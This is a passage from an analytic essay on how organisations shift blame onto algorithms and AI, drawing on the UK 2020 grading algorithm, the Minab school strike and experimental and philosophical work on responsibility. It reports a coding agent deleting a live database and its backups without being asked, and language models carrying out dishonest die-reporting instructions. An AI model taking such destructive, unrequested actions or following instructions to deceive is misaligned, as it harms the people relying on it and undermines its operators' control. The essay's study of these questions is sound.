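On results day, 13 August, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the grades "robust" and "dependable". Four days later, after protests, ministers and Ofqual agreed to let pupils have their teachers' estimates instead. On 26 August Johnson told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades.

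The algorithm worked as its makers intended, although the word "mutant" implies otherwise. It was a conventional statistical model rather than a modern AI system, and it kept the national results fairly close to those of earlier years, as Williamson had asked. Its design meant that a strong pupil at a school with weak past results could lose a grade. If nobody at the school had got a top grade in a subject for several years, its pupils were unlikely to get one in 2020, however good they were.

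Johnson's government had set the aim and vouched for the results, yet he offered the algorithm as the explanation and gave no reason for the aim. His remark had the elements of agency laundering, but it largely failed to conceal the government's role because Williamson's instruction was public and members of parliament could question him and Ofqual about it. Johnson could have given a respectable reason for the aim, which is that a sharp rise in grades in one year makes it harder for universities and employers to compare those pupils with earlier ones. He could have told the pupils that the government had cared about this and had underestimated how unfair the method would be to some of them.

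PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, had a fair complaint about an AI system when it lost its database in April 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing. According to Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent ran into a mismatch in its login credentials and, instead of asking for help, tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume contained the live customer data. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage.

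The founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself, and it produced what he called a "written confession" listing the safety rules it had broken. He titled his post about the incident *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (lifeof_jer). The trade press took up the theme with headlines such as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

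The agent's confession is weaker evidence than a person's would be. We usually assume that a person who confesses remembers why she acted and can face the consequences. A language model writes its explanation after the event, in response to a request, and the text may not match the process that led to the deletion. The list may show that the agent could state the rules, but it does not explain why the agent broke them, and it is no substitute for an account from the people who gave the agent its access.

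Railway's interface let a single call delete a volume with no confirmation step, and Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the live data, so one call destroyed both. The permissions on the access tokens, which work like passwords for programs, were broad enough that an agent working in staging could reach the live system. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* describes these arrangements and notes that Crane gave them more weight than the model's "deranged" behaviour. Railway had also been promoting coding agents to its customers. In his post, Crane dismissed "AI deleted some data, oops" as the surface story and blamed failures at two vendors.

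So it was fair to say that the agent deleted the database without being asked. Crane also named the tool and model he had used and described how they had reached the data, which gave readers what they needed to question everyone involved. That made his post an explanation rather than an excuse like Johnson's remark.

PocketOS still has to account for its own part in the loss. It was responsible for its customers' records, it chose to use the agent, and after the deletion its staff had to rebuild what they could by hand. A car rental firm that lost its bookings could reasonably ask why PocketOS had no recent copy stored elsewhere. Crane's complaints about Railway and Cursor may all be correct, but they don't explain why PocketOS lacked that copy.

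### "Nobody could have foreseen it"

People can guard against a kind of accident without predicting its details. Nobody at PocketOS could have predicted that the agent would delete that particular volume, but the danger of keeping backups on the same volume as the data was foreseeable. A tired employee with the same token could also have deleted the volume, and the backups would have disappeared just as quickly.

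The British government had a more specific warning in 2020 from events in Scotland, which had also used past school results to adjust teachers' estimates. Scotland published its grades on 4 August and withdrew the reductions after protests on 11 August, two days before pupils in England received their grades.

It can take months to find out what people knew. On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel launched a war against Iran, American missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. People soon suspected that AI had played a part. According to The Decoder, the US military was reportedly using AI for target selection on a large scale for the first time, and Anthropic's Claude had suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day as part of Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System.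 Air Force Times reported that on 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target.

Six days later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who traced the error to human analysts. The building had once been inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the targeting database still listed it as military. Just Security also describes a preliminary inquiry that attributed the strike to outdated coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Albergotti added that human reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target, which was a plausible defence of them given what was public in March.

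Later reports weakened it. In 2019, seven years before the strike, an analyst had noted that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the remark in a tool with no connection to the targeting database. Others then reviewed the site several times without correcting the database entry, according to press reports that senators cited in a July letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that the intelligence was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. The commanders therefore had reason to check.

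In September, reporting again linked AI to the strike. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. The officials cited bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much reliance on Maven. Staff had entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. Maven had also cut the time needed to work on target lists from hours to minutes, which left less time to notice a mistake.

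These officials are anonymous and the full report remains secret, so its findings may differ from their account. If the officials are right, the claim in March that humans rather than AI were to blame was too simple. Maven quickly passed along a false entry it had not created to people who trusted Maven to catch such errors.

The Pentagon has not used AI to launder its agency here. The people who blamed AI in March were mostly critics of the strike, while Pentagon officials have stressed that Maven does not select targets independently and that human commanders decide, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The Pentagon is responsible for its strikes and made Maven part of its planning, but it has not used Maven's qualities to explain this one. It has failed in a more ordinary way, by not giving an account of the strike. Investigators submitted a first version of their report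 in April, and Congress was still asking for it in July. President Trump initially said that Iran had hit the school, and later doubted that anybody would ever be able to say what happened. With a report already written, that doubt is even harder to accept than a claim that nobody could have foreseen the strike on the school.

Critics can therefore blame AI too much for a harm without any help from the organisation responsible, and their mistake may benefit that organisation. If asked whether AI chose the target, Pentagon officials can truthfully answer that commanders did, without mentioning the 2019 note or the warnings that commanders bypassed.

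Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data. After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This shows that it was possible to build the check some users had imagined, though it does not prove that Palantir was at fault for leaving it out earlier. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played. If so, Anthropic, which developed one part of the system, could not have given a full account even if it had wanted to.

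Some important decisions had nothing to do with software. Torpey reports that the US Defense Department had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent in recent years. The team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, went from ten people to one, and nobody from any of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

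## Does blaming a machine work, and does it change how people behave?

When Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, Lufthansa lost its biggest competitor on flights within Germany, and passengers soon noticed a sharp rise in its fares. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system, which had supposedly responded to a spike in demand. This did little to calm the public. Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's Federal Cartel Office, said that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) treated Mundt's remark as a claim about how people behave and tested it in a laboratory in *Hiding Behind Machines*.

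Onlookers might be more lenient with someone if a machine did the damage, and people might do things through a machine that they would not do in person. The evidence for leniency is mixed. The evidence that people behave worse when they can act through a machine is stronger, but fear of other people's blame does not seem to be the main reason.

### A machine that solves puzzles

Feier and colleagues ran their experiment at a German university in 2019 with 149 participants, whose average age was 23. Each participant had five minutes to solve ten picture puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would count toward another participant's pay. The substitute was another person in the session for about half the participants and an algorithm for the rest. The experimenters programmed the algorithm to make mistakes as often as the people in the room did, and showed everyone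 a chart of how the possible substitutes had performed, so nobody had reason to think the machine was better or worse than a human. A random draw then selected one of the ten puzzles, and the other participant received extra money if the answer to it was right.

That other participant could reward or punish the person who had chosen for her by adding or deducting up to €4. She named an amount for each possibility before learning what had happened. The averages below are in the experiment's currency, where 10 units were worth €1.

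| What the person did | Reward after success | Reward after failure | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used her own answers (human substitute available) | 20.28 | 7.29 | 12.99 |
| Delegated to a human | 20.94 | 8.26 | 12.68 |
| Used her own answers (machine available) | 23.78 | 8.53 | 15.25 |
| Delegated to a machine | 27.00 | 12.96 | 14.04 |

On average, people gave each other money even after a failure, so "blame" here means a smaller gift. After a failure, participants gave 4.43 units more to someone who had relied on the machine than to someone who had relied on her own answers. Chance would produce a gap that large about 4 per cent of the time. When the substitute was a person, the gap was only 0.97 units, which could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame onto a machine but not onto another person.

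The figures do not quite support this. A clear result in one group and an unclear result in the other do not establish that the groups differ, and Feier and colleagues report no direct test of the difference. After a failure, people who had used a machine received 12.96 units on average, and people who had used a human received 8.26. A rough test based on the reported averages and standard deviations suggests that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

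The last column of the table raises another doubt, because participants were also somewhat more generous to machine users after a success. The difference in how they treated success and failure was therefore almost as large for machine users as for people in the same group who did the work themselves. Machine users may have received a small bonus whatever the outcome, rather than protection when they failed.

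Of the participants who could delegate to the machine, 56 per cent did so, compared with 46 per cent of those who could delegate to a human, a difference that could be due to chance. People mostly delegated when they thought they had made many mistakes themselves, which is a sensible reason. But an experiment of this size could easily miss a real difference of ten percentage points, so it does not prove that people ignore the chance to avoid blame.

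### Outrage at discrimination

Machines seem to make more of a difference to blame for discrimination, which usually reflects on a person's character, than for a wrong answer to a puzzle, which does not. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman and colleagues report eight studies in which people read about hiring decisions that discriminated against women. Readers were less outraged when an algorithm had made the decisions than when a person had. They were also less inclined to hold the company responsible or to find it legally liable. The main reason was that they did not think of an algorithm as prejudiced.

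They were right that the algorithm has no contempt for women. But a company can be at fault without being prejudiced, for example if it never checked whom its program was rejecting. The public's leniency will also protect an employer who uses a model to hide deliberate prejudice.

Bigman and colleagues found that algorithms also reduce praise. A company gained less credit when its algorithm made hiring fairer than when its employees did. Feier and colleagues found no such loss after success at a puzzle. The two results may be compatible, since praise for fair hiring is partly praise for the company's motives, and solving a puzzle doesn't require good motives.

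In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) asked how people distribute blame among an AI system, its designers and its users. They ran three studies with 1,153 participants. In the first, a simple explanation from the system of its decision did not change how much participants blamed any of the three. But when the explanation was plainly discriminatory, because it referred to race or gender, participants blamed the designers and users more but did not blame the system more.

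This seems like good news for anyone worried about companies hiding behind algorithms, and it may be compatible with the outrage studies, which made a different comparison. Bigman and colleagues compared an algorithm with a person, whereas Lima and colleagues compared an algorithm that discriminated openly with one that did not. People may be angrier at a company once they can see that its algorithm discriminates, but still less angry than if a manager had done the same thing.

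Across the three studies, blame for designers depended largely on how unfair the decision seemed, and blame for users more on how harmful it seemed. Neither had much effect on blame for the machine, which depended on whether participants thought machines can be blamed. Those who thought so blamed the system as much as they blamed the people, and the others did not blame it. This last finding is less secure than the others because it rests on the reasons participants wrote down. Lima and colleagues turned to those reasons in their third study after their descriptions of the system, which were meant to vary how autonomous it seemed, failed to change participants' impressions.

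Participants also blamed designers and users heavily. People can blame a machine without blaming the humans involved any less. A customer can be furious with a chatbot and just as furious with the airline that installed it.

Earlier experiments reviewed by Lima and colleagues had mixed results. In one, people blamed AI and human decision-makers about equally for bail decisions. In another, they blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. Some research suggests that people overreact to crashes by self-driving cars, and after one such car killed a pedestrian, members of the public vandalised others. An early study found that people blamed a machine's user less when the machine explained its own mistake, but Lima and colleagues did not find this effect. Using a machine may weaken people's reaction when they mainly object to a bad motive, and strengthen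 it when they fear physical harm. Nobody has tested this across different kinds of case, but it would explain why a bank might gain from blaming its algorithm while a maker of driverless taxis would not.

The words used to describe a system can also shift responsibility from one person to another. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein and colleagues described an art-making system to some people as a tool and to others as a humanlike agent. People given the humanlike description assigned more responsibility to the system and to the technologist who had developed it, and less to the artist who had used it. If the same holds for harms, deployers can reduce their own blame by talking about their AI as though it were a colleague, and developers would be blamed more.

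### Human go-betweens

People can also distance themselves from a selfish act by having another person carry it out. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), gave participants money that they could share with a stranger. Some participants decided how much to share, while others chose one of several competing agents to decide for them. Those who used agents tended to choose ones who shared very little, so they didn't have to ask for a selfish split, and the strangers received much less than when participants decided for themselves. The department chair in Rubel and colleagues' example did much the same when she filled a committee with people who already agreed with her.

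In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment (*Shifting the Blame*, 2012), one player could divide 20 points equally among four people, or give 9 each to herself and a deputy and leave 1 each for the other two. She could also let the deputy choose. The other two could then punish. When the deputy chose the unfair division, they mostly punished the deputy and spared the player who had delegated. Players also delegated more often when they could be punished. In other experiments that Feier and colleagues mention, delegators escaped some of the blame even when the go-between had no real power over the outcome.

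So people can be effective scapegoats, although those in the German puzzle experiment apparently were not. The results probably differ because Bartling and Fischbacher's deputy made a greedy choice on purpose, and the victims could punish him for it. In the puzzle experiment, the human substitute had only made a mistake, before anyone delegated to her, and participants could reward or punish only the person who had relied on her. These results therefore don't show that machines are generally better scapegoats than people.

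Working with a machine does not always make people more selfish, either. In an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp, which Feier and colleagues also describe, players divided money either in all-human teams or with a machine. Feelings of guilt and responsibility did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Players made slightly fewer selfish choices when their partner was a machine, but this could have been chance.

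### Asking for profit instead of a lie

A much larger project found that the form of the instruction matters a great deal. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it. They earned more money for reporting a higher number, and they could easily lie.

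Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine do it, and instructed the machine in one of three ways:

- They wrote explicit rules, stating which number the machine should report for each possible roll.
- They chose the examples from which the machine would learn, which could be honest or dishonest. This is a simple form of *supervised learning*.
- They set a goal on a scale that ran from maximum accuracy to maximum profit.

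About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75 per cent when they wrote rules for a machine and only 12 to 16 per cent when they set it a goal. Choosing the examples for the machine also led to more cheating than writing rules. These effects appeared whether participants had to use a machine or could choose to.

Participants who cheated by giving the machine a rule had to write something like "if the roll is 2, report 6", which is an instruction to lie. Those who gave it a goal only had to move a setting toward profit, which got them the same money without spelling out what they were doing. No victim could punish them, so they probably weren't trying to avoid blame from others. More likely, setting a goal made it easier to think of themselves as honest.

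Some participants may have been careless rather than dishonest. "Maximise profit" is an ordinary goal to give software, and a person in a hurry might not realise that the only way to make more money in a die-rolling task is to misreport the roll. The difference is small for the people who lose money, and it is hard to detect in a company, where a manager who asks a pricing system to raise revenue may never ask how it does so.

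Köbis and colleagues also let people write instructions in plain language, either to another person or to a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots. Participants did not always ask the machine to cheat more than they asked a human, but the machines were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the particular task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The studies used models available by 2025, and newer ones may refuse more often, though that would not affect the findings about people's instructions.

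Anyone who wants a human to cheat for them has to find someone willing. This was easy in Hamman and colleagues' experiment, because the agents were competing for work and did well by being selfish. It is harder in most offices, where a subordinate asked to falsify the accounts may refuse or report the request to a regulator. A machine that complies removes that obstacle, even if the person giving the instruction is no more dishonest than before. Part of the harm in delegating to AI may therefore come from losing subordinates who might refuse, regardless of whom people blame afterwards.

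### ALEX-3, your new colleague

Some companies now list AI agents on their organisational charts, with job titles and performance targets. In a survey of 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23 per cent said their organisation did this (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*). Three of the four researchers work at the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy.

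The researchers then gave managers 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets. Within each field, the documents differed only in who was said to have drafted them. Some managers read that they had produced the drafts themselves with an AI tool, some that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had written them, and some that a human employee called Alex had. Afterwards, each manager divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the organisation's leadership and the AI system.

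Among the 813 managers in the final analysis, describing the AI as an employee had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. An effect appeared only among managers whose companies already had AI agents on their organisation charts. In that group, the "AI employee" label lowered the score for finding errors by 7 percentage points from the 44 per cent scored with the "AI tool" label. Managers also assigned about 9 points less accountability to themselves and about 8 more to the AI, and were 22 percentage points more likely to request an additional review. The human employee's drafts produced no comparable changes.

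This is the best available evidence on how managers treat AI agents at work, but it has several weaknesses. The group with AI on the chart had fewer than 200 members, split among three descriptions, if it made up about the same share of the final sample as of the survey. The researchers could not randomly assign companies to put AI on their charts, though they found that company size, industry and the manager's own use of AI did not explain the pattern. The descriptions also differed in more than the word "employee". The finance managers read that they had "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 was described as having been on the team for six months, and it is reasonable to check a newer tool more carefully.

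The accountability scores also need careful interpretation because the points had to add up to 100, so a manager could not give more to the AI without taking some from a person. Participants in Lima and colleagues' studies blamed several parties heavily at once, and these managers might have done the same if the question had allowed it.

BCG's summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a Harvard Business Review article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), describes a study of more than 1,200 managers, who found 18 per cent fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee. The summary omits that the effects came from a minority of the managers. According to Fortune (2026), Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, thinks people who worked with humanlike AI were in effect becoming lazier because they felt able to shift accountability. He may be right, but the managers answered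 the accountability question only after they had finished checking. Those who knew they had rushed may then have tried to place the responsibility elsewhere, so the careless checking may have come first.

The additional reviews may also have a kinder explanation. The experiment paid managers for requesting a review if they had caught fewer than half the errors and charged them if they had caught most, so managers who had checked badly had good reason to ask for help. In a real company, these reviews would still be expensive because a second person would have to do the first person's job. The second person might also assume that ALEX-3 or the first reviewer had been careful.

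*Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports on an October 2026 study from the Wharton business school, in which managers said it was unclear who should be held responsible when more autonomous AI systems go wrong. A survey cannot establish whether this uncertainty makes people check the systems' work less. But if a company has not decided who is accountable for an agent's work, nobody there can easily contradict a manager who says the agent was accountable.

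### What a smaller penalty does to precautions

If blaming a machine does make people more lenient, that leniency can lead to harm, because a company that expects to get off lightly has less reason to be careful before anything goes wrong.

In this example with invented numbers, a company can take a precaution that costs 10. Without it, the company's AI system will fail, and the failure carries a 50 per cent chance of a penalty of 30. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 30 = 15, so the precaution pays for itself. If the company can halve the penalty by blaming the machine, the expected penalty falls to 0.5 × 15 = 7.5. This is less than the cost of the precaution, so a company that considers only its own costs will skip it and let the system fail.

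The harm to customers is the same in both cases. If it comes to 100, the company has saved 10 and done them ten times as much harm.

A weaker excuse may not change the company's decision. The precaution is worthwhile as long as the penalty is above 20, so blaming the machine would have to cut the penalty by more than a third before the company dropped the precaution. In the German puzzle experiment, failing cost people who used the machine about 8 per cent less than people in the same group who used their own answers. If real penalties shrank by the same proportion, the expected penalty would be 13.8. This company would still take the precaution, but a company whose precaution costs 14 would not.

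The excuse can also reduce the chance of a penalty instead of its size, which is how agency laundering works. If a company hides its part so well that people hold it to account half as often, its expected penalty is 0.25 × 30, again 7.5.

Feier and colleagues suggest that institutions should hold companies liable for what their machines do, to make up for the public's reluctance to blame those companies. In the illustration, if a regulator fixes the penalty at 30 whatever the company says about its algorithm, the company again has a reason to take the precaution. The penalty does not help if the regulator never learns that there was a decision to investigate.

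### From the laboratory to a scandal

The puzzle experiment tested whether relying on a machine wins leniency by itself, because the person who had delegated could not say anything and so never blamed the machine. An excuse might add to that leniency, or it might annoy people and remove it, as Lufthansa's apparently did. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot and Boris Johnson's remark about a "mutant algorithm" were no more successful.

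Public scandals like these are a poor sample for judging how often organisations succeed in blaming their machines, since they became well known partly because people saw through the excuse. A customer who accepts that "the system" turned down her application will probably not complain, and no journalist will write about her.

Researchers avoid this problem in experiments by deciding in advance who sees what, but they do so by telling participants the facts. A person who reads a short invented case, or *vignette*, learns that an algorithm rejected the women and that a company used it. A victim of agency laundering lacks this kind of information. Vignettes can measure how people respond to a machine's part in a harm once they know about it, but they reveal little about how often people fail to discover the human decision behind the harm.

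The stakes are also much lower in experiments than in real cases. A student in Germany could take at most €4 from someone she would not meet again in the experiment. A company that harms its customers may face lawsuits, resignations and months of press coverage, and the known facts may change during that time, as they did after the strike on the school in Minab. Someone's first reaction to a paragraph about an algorithm is a poor guide to what she will think after learning that the company ignored three warnings. Courts and regulators also have to follow rules that do not depend on how outraged people are.

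Small stakes are less of a problem for the studies of dishonesty, at least as evidence that the form of an instruction matters. If people avoid spelling out a lie when only a few coins are at stake, they may well do the same for a bonus. But the participants worked alone, while a manager who sets a profit target for an AI system has colleagues and lawyers who may object or may want the same bonus.

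A better test would compare what happened to companies after similar real failures that they did or did not blame on an AI system. But companies choose when to use the excuse. They may use it mostly when the AI really was at fault, or when they have no better defence, and either would distort the comparison.

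## Could it be true that no person is to blame?

The excuse may sometimes be true. Some accidents are nobody's fault, and a machine that learns could do harm that no person could control or predict. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that such cases would become more common, and gave them the name philosophers still use. If he is right, a company that says nobody is to blame is sometimes right too, though it may still have a lot to explain.

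### A toy that learns to gallop

Matthias starts from the premise that it is fair to hold someone responsible only if she had enough control over what happened, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. An operator who has read an ordinary machine's manual knows what the machine will do, so she is responsible for the results as long as it behaves as described. If it does not, the manufacturer is responsible. Similarly, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible.

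Learning machines upset this arrangement. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which its designer cannot read like lines of code, so she has to infer from tests what the network will do. Some systems keep learning by trial and error after they enter service, so her test results go out of date. For example, lifts in an office tower might learn to wait at the 34th floor during a week-long conference there, and would have to change again when it ended. Such systems normally make mistakes as they adapt. Often nobody can supervise the system either, because it works too fast or replaces an absent expert, like a program that diagnoses lung cancer in districts with no senior pathologist.

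So the designer loses control without the operator gaining it. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control to fairly be held responsible for what such a machine does. He thinks society will not give these machines up, and so faces a responsibility gap.

One of Matthias's examples is based on AIBO, a robot dog that Sony introduced in 1999. He imagines an advanced version that adjusts its own gait and learns that galloping saves battery power. While running around a flat, it collides with a small child and injures him. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, or the parents who switched the toy on, or nobody.

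Many current chatbots and coding agents run on models whose weights stay fixed during use, so the point about learning in operation does not apply to them directly. The point about foresight still applies, because a developer can test a model for months and not know what an agent will do when it encounters a mismatch in its login credentials, as the agent at PocketOS did.

### The surrendering soldiers

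In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It bombs them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and a human who acted on that reason would face a war crimes charge.

Sparrow finds nobody who could fairly stand trial. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience can make choices they didn't predict or encourage. The commander accepts a risk when he launches it, as he does when he fires artillery shells that may land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison holds for the weapons of his day but fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow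 compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too immature to be responsible.

Sparrow concludes that armies should not use these weapons, because respect for an enemy requires that somebody be able to answer for killing him. A commander therefore cannot excuse a massacre by citing Sparrow, because if nobody could answer for the weapon's choices, that was a reason not to launch it.

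The comparison with child soldiers also works against Sparrow. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook edited by Nathalie Smuha, describes an officer who arms a child to fight the enemy, and the child kills innocent civilians. Most people would hold the officer responsible, even though he was not controlling the child at the time, because he knew that something like this might happen and that he would not be able to stop it.

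### The decision to sell

Rubel and colleagues treat the toy robot in much the same way. While Matthias asks who controlled it during the collision, they ask who developed, advertised and sold an unpredictable toy big and mobile enough to knock over a toddler. The manufacturer had full control over that decision, so they count its plea of unpredictability as agency laundering. They add that someone might set up a system specifically so that nobody can hold her to account later, which they call pre-emptive laundering.

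Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he writes that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it if the manual did not properly describe the dangers. He calls this a separate matter, but it is probably the main question for the injured child's parents.

However, in Rubel and colleagues' story, the manufacturer had not fully tested whether the toy could injure a toddler, so it was careless and is easy to blame. Suppose instead that it had run the toy for thousands of hours around child-sized dummies, limited its speed and padded its edges, and the toy still hurt someone. The manufacturer would have to defend its decision to sell the toy, but the defence might succeed. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether genuine responsibility gaps exist. If they do, this is the kind of case where we might find one.

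The philosopher Sven Nyholm assigns responsibility to the people who supervise an automated system and can change it. If the toy's manufacturer receives data from customers' homes and can send out new software, it has a kind of control that Matthias's designer lacked. It could have noticed the galloping and stopped it. This answer works well for the many AI systems that developers continue to run or update, but less well for a product that nobody monitors or a supervisor who has two seconds to react.

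### Which child, and some child

Matthias argues in another footnote that a manufacturer's ability to estimate how often its machines will fail does not help to decide who is responsible, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors.

But it does help. To use invented numbers, if a company sells 100,000 robot dogs and its tests suggest that each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of injuring a child within a year, it should expect 100,000 ÷ 20,000 = 5 injuries. If the injuries are independent of one another, the chance that no child is hurt is (1 − 1/20,000) raised to the power of 100,000, or about 0.7 per cent. The company can therefore be more than 99 per cent sure that at least one child will be hurt, even though it doesn't know which child it will be or that galloping will be the cause.

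The chapter in Smuha's handbook defends this kind of foresight with the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car at that moment and could not have known when a seizure would come, but she knew that one might, and she chose to drive. The chapter puts a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the owner of a self-driving car in the same position. These machines can cause familiar kinds of accidents, which anyone who uses them has a duty to think about.

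This goes a little too far. Every motorist knows she may hit a cyclist, but nobody should blame her if she was driving carefully when one swerved into her path. The driver with epilepsy is to blame if her risk was much higher than other people's and she could have taken the bus. Someone who buys a self-driving car because it crashes less often than she does has arguably made the safer choice. A person who can foresee a kind of harm must weigh the risk and reduce it, and she deserves blame if she does that badly. Even according to the chapter, a gap may remain where people could not have foreseen the consequences.

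### Careful people

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, uses the importance of care to challenge the claim that AI creates such gaps. He defines a gap as a case in which a system's autonomy makes it unfair to blame anyone for what the system did. He then describes an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate its risks, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, even though she could not control the vehicle or predict its movements with any precision.

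Gaps therefore cannot arise where somebody was careless or malicious. Anyone who believes in gaps has to describe a case where the machine's autonomy excuses a person who would have been to blame for doing the same damage with an ordinary machine. Königs thinks nobody has yet specified when this happens.

Perhaps nobody can be blamed. A manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution would also be blameless for harm caused by a clockwork dog. In that case a responsibility gap is an accident, and societies already deal with accidents. Matthias himself observes that if a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle down a hole in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and everybody shares the cost.

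AI could still change how many harms are accidents of this sort. When a tired lorry driver kills a cyclist, there is usually someone to blame. If carefully built driverless lorries replace tired drivers, fewer cyclists may die, but more of the deaths may be nobody's fault. Johannes Himmelreich, who denies that gaps arise, includes this contrast in his definition. He says a gap exists only if a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Königs objects that this depends on which human we imagine, since a driver who had a sudden stroke would also be blameless.

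Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects responsibility gaps for a different reason, which is that he thinks responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to new technology. People can invent new ways of holding each other responsible. But Matthias was worried about whether the blame would be fair, and a society can always find someone to blame if it is willing to be less fair.

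Sometimes people say that nobody is responsible when nobody has worked out who is. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that supposed responsibility gaps are cases either of group responsibility or of the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contributed to a harm that it is hard to divide the responsibility among them. The chapter in Smuha's handbook gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship was already unstable. Several people were responsible, but it was difficult to establish each person's share. After an AI failure, the company that claims there is a responsibility gap often holds the records that would help to establish those shares.

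### What the lorry driver owes

Part of the dispute is about what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), trace this disagreement to an older debate over how much weight to give reactions such as resentment. Blame is only one possible response to a harm, and other responses are easier to defend when nobody was at fault.

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver does not deserve blame. But if the parents ask him what happened and he says it was bad luck and has nothing to do with him, he treats them with contempt. He owes them an account of what he did and what care he took, even if only a sentence or two. On Kiener's view, a person is answerable for a harm, even if she was not at fault, when she caused or contributed to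 it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind.

This would mean that AI produces too much responsibility rather than too little. Kiener imagines a car whose software, designed by Carol, speeds up when fog briefly seems to clear. Its owner, Dan, has bought tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet roads. The car skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused. Carol and Dan must both answer for the crash, and so must any testers, regulators and consultants who contributed. The victims cannot question all of them, and it would be arbitrary to pick one or two.

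One solution is for somebody to volunteer to take responsibility for the harm an AI system causes. In an earlier paper, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener asks whether certain people could do this just by declaring it. Critics object that words cannot create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener now replies that the words do not need to, because these people were already answerable. When one of them comes forward, the victims can question her without singling her out unfairly.

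Other philosophers, including David Shoemaker, deny that the lorry driver is answerable, since the accident reveals nothing about his judgement. Kiener admits that his own argument is not conclusive. The disagreement matters little in the case of the toy, because the manufacturer exercised judgement when it designed and sold the toy, and the parents may ask about that judgement on either view.

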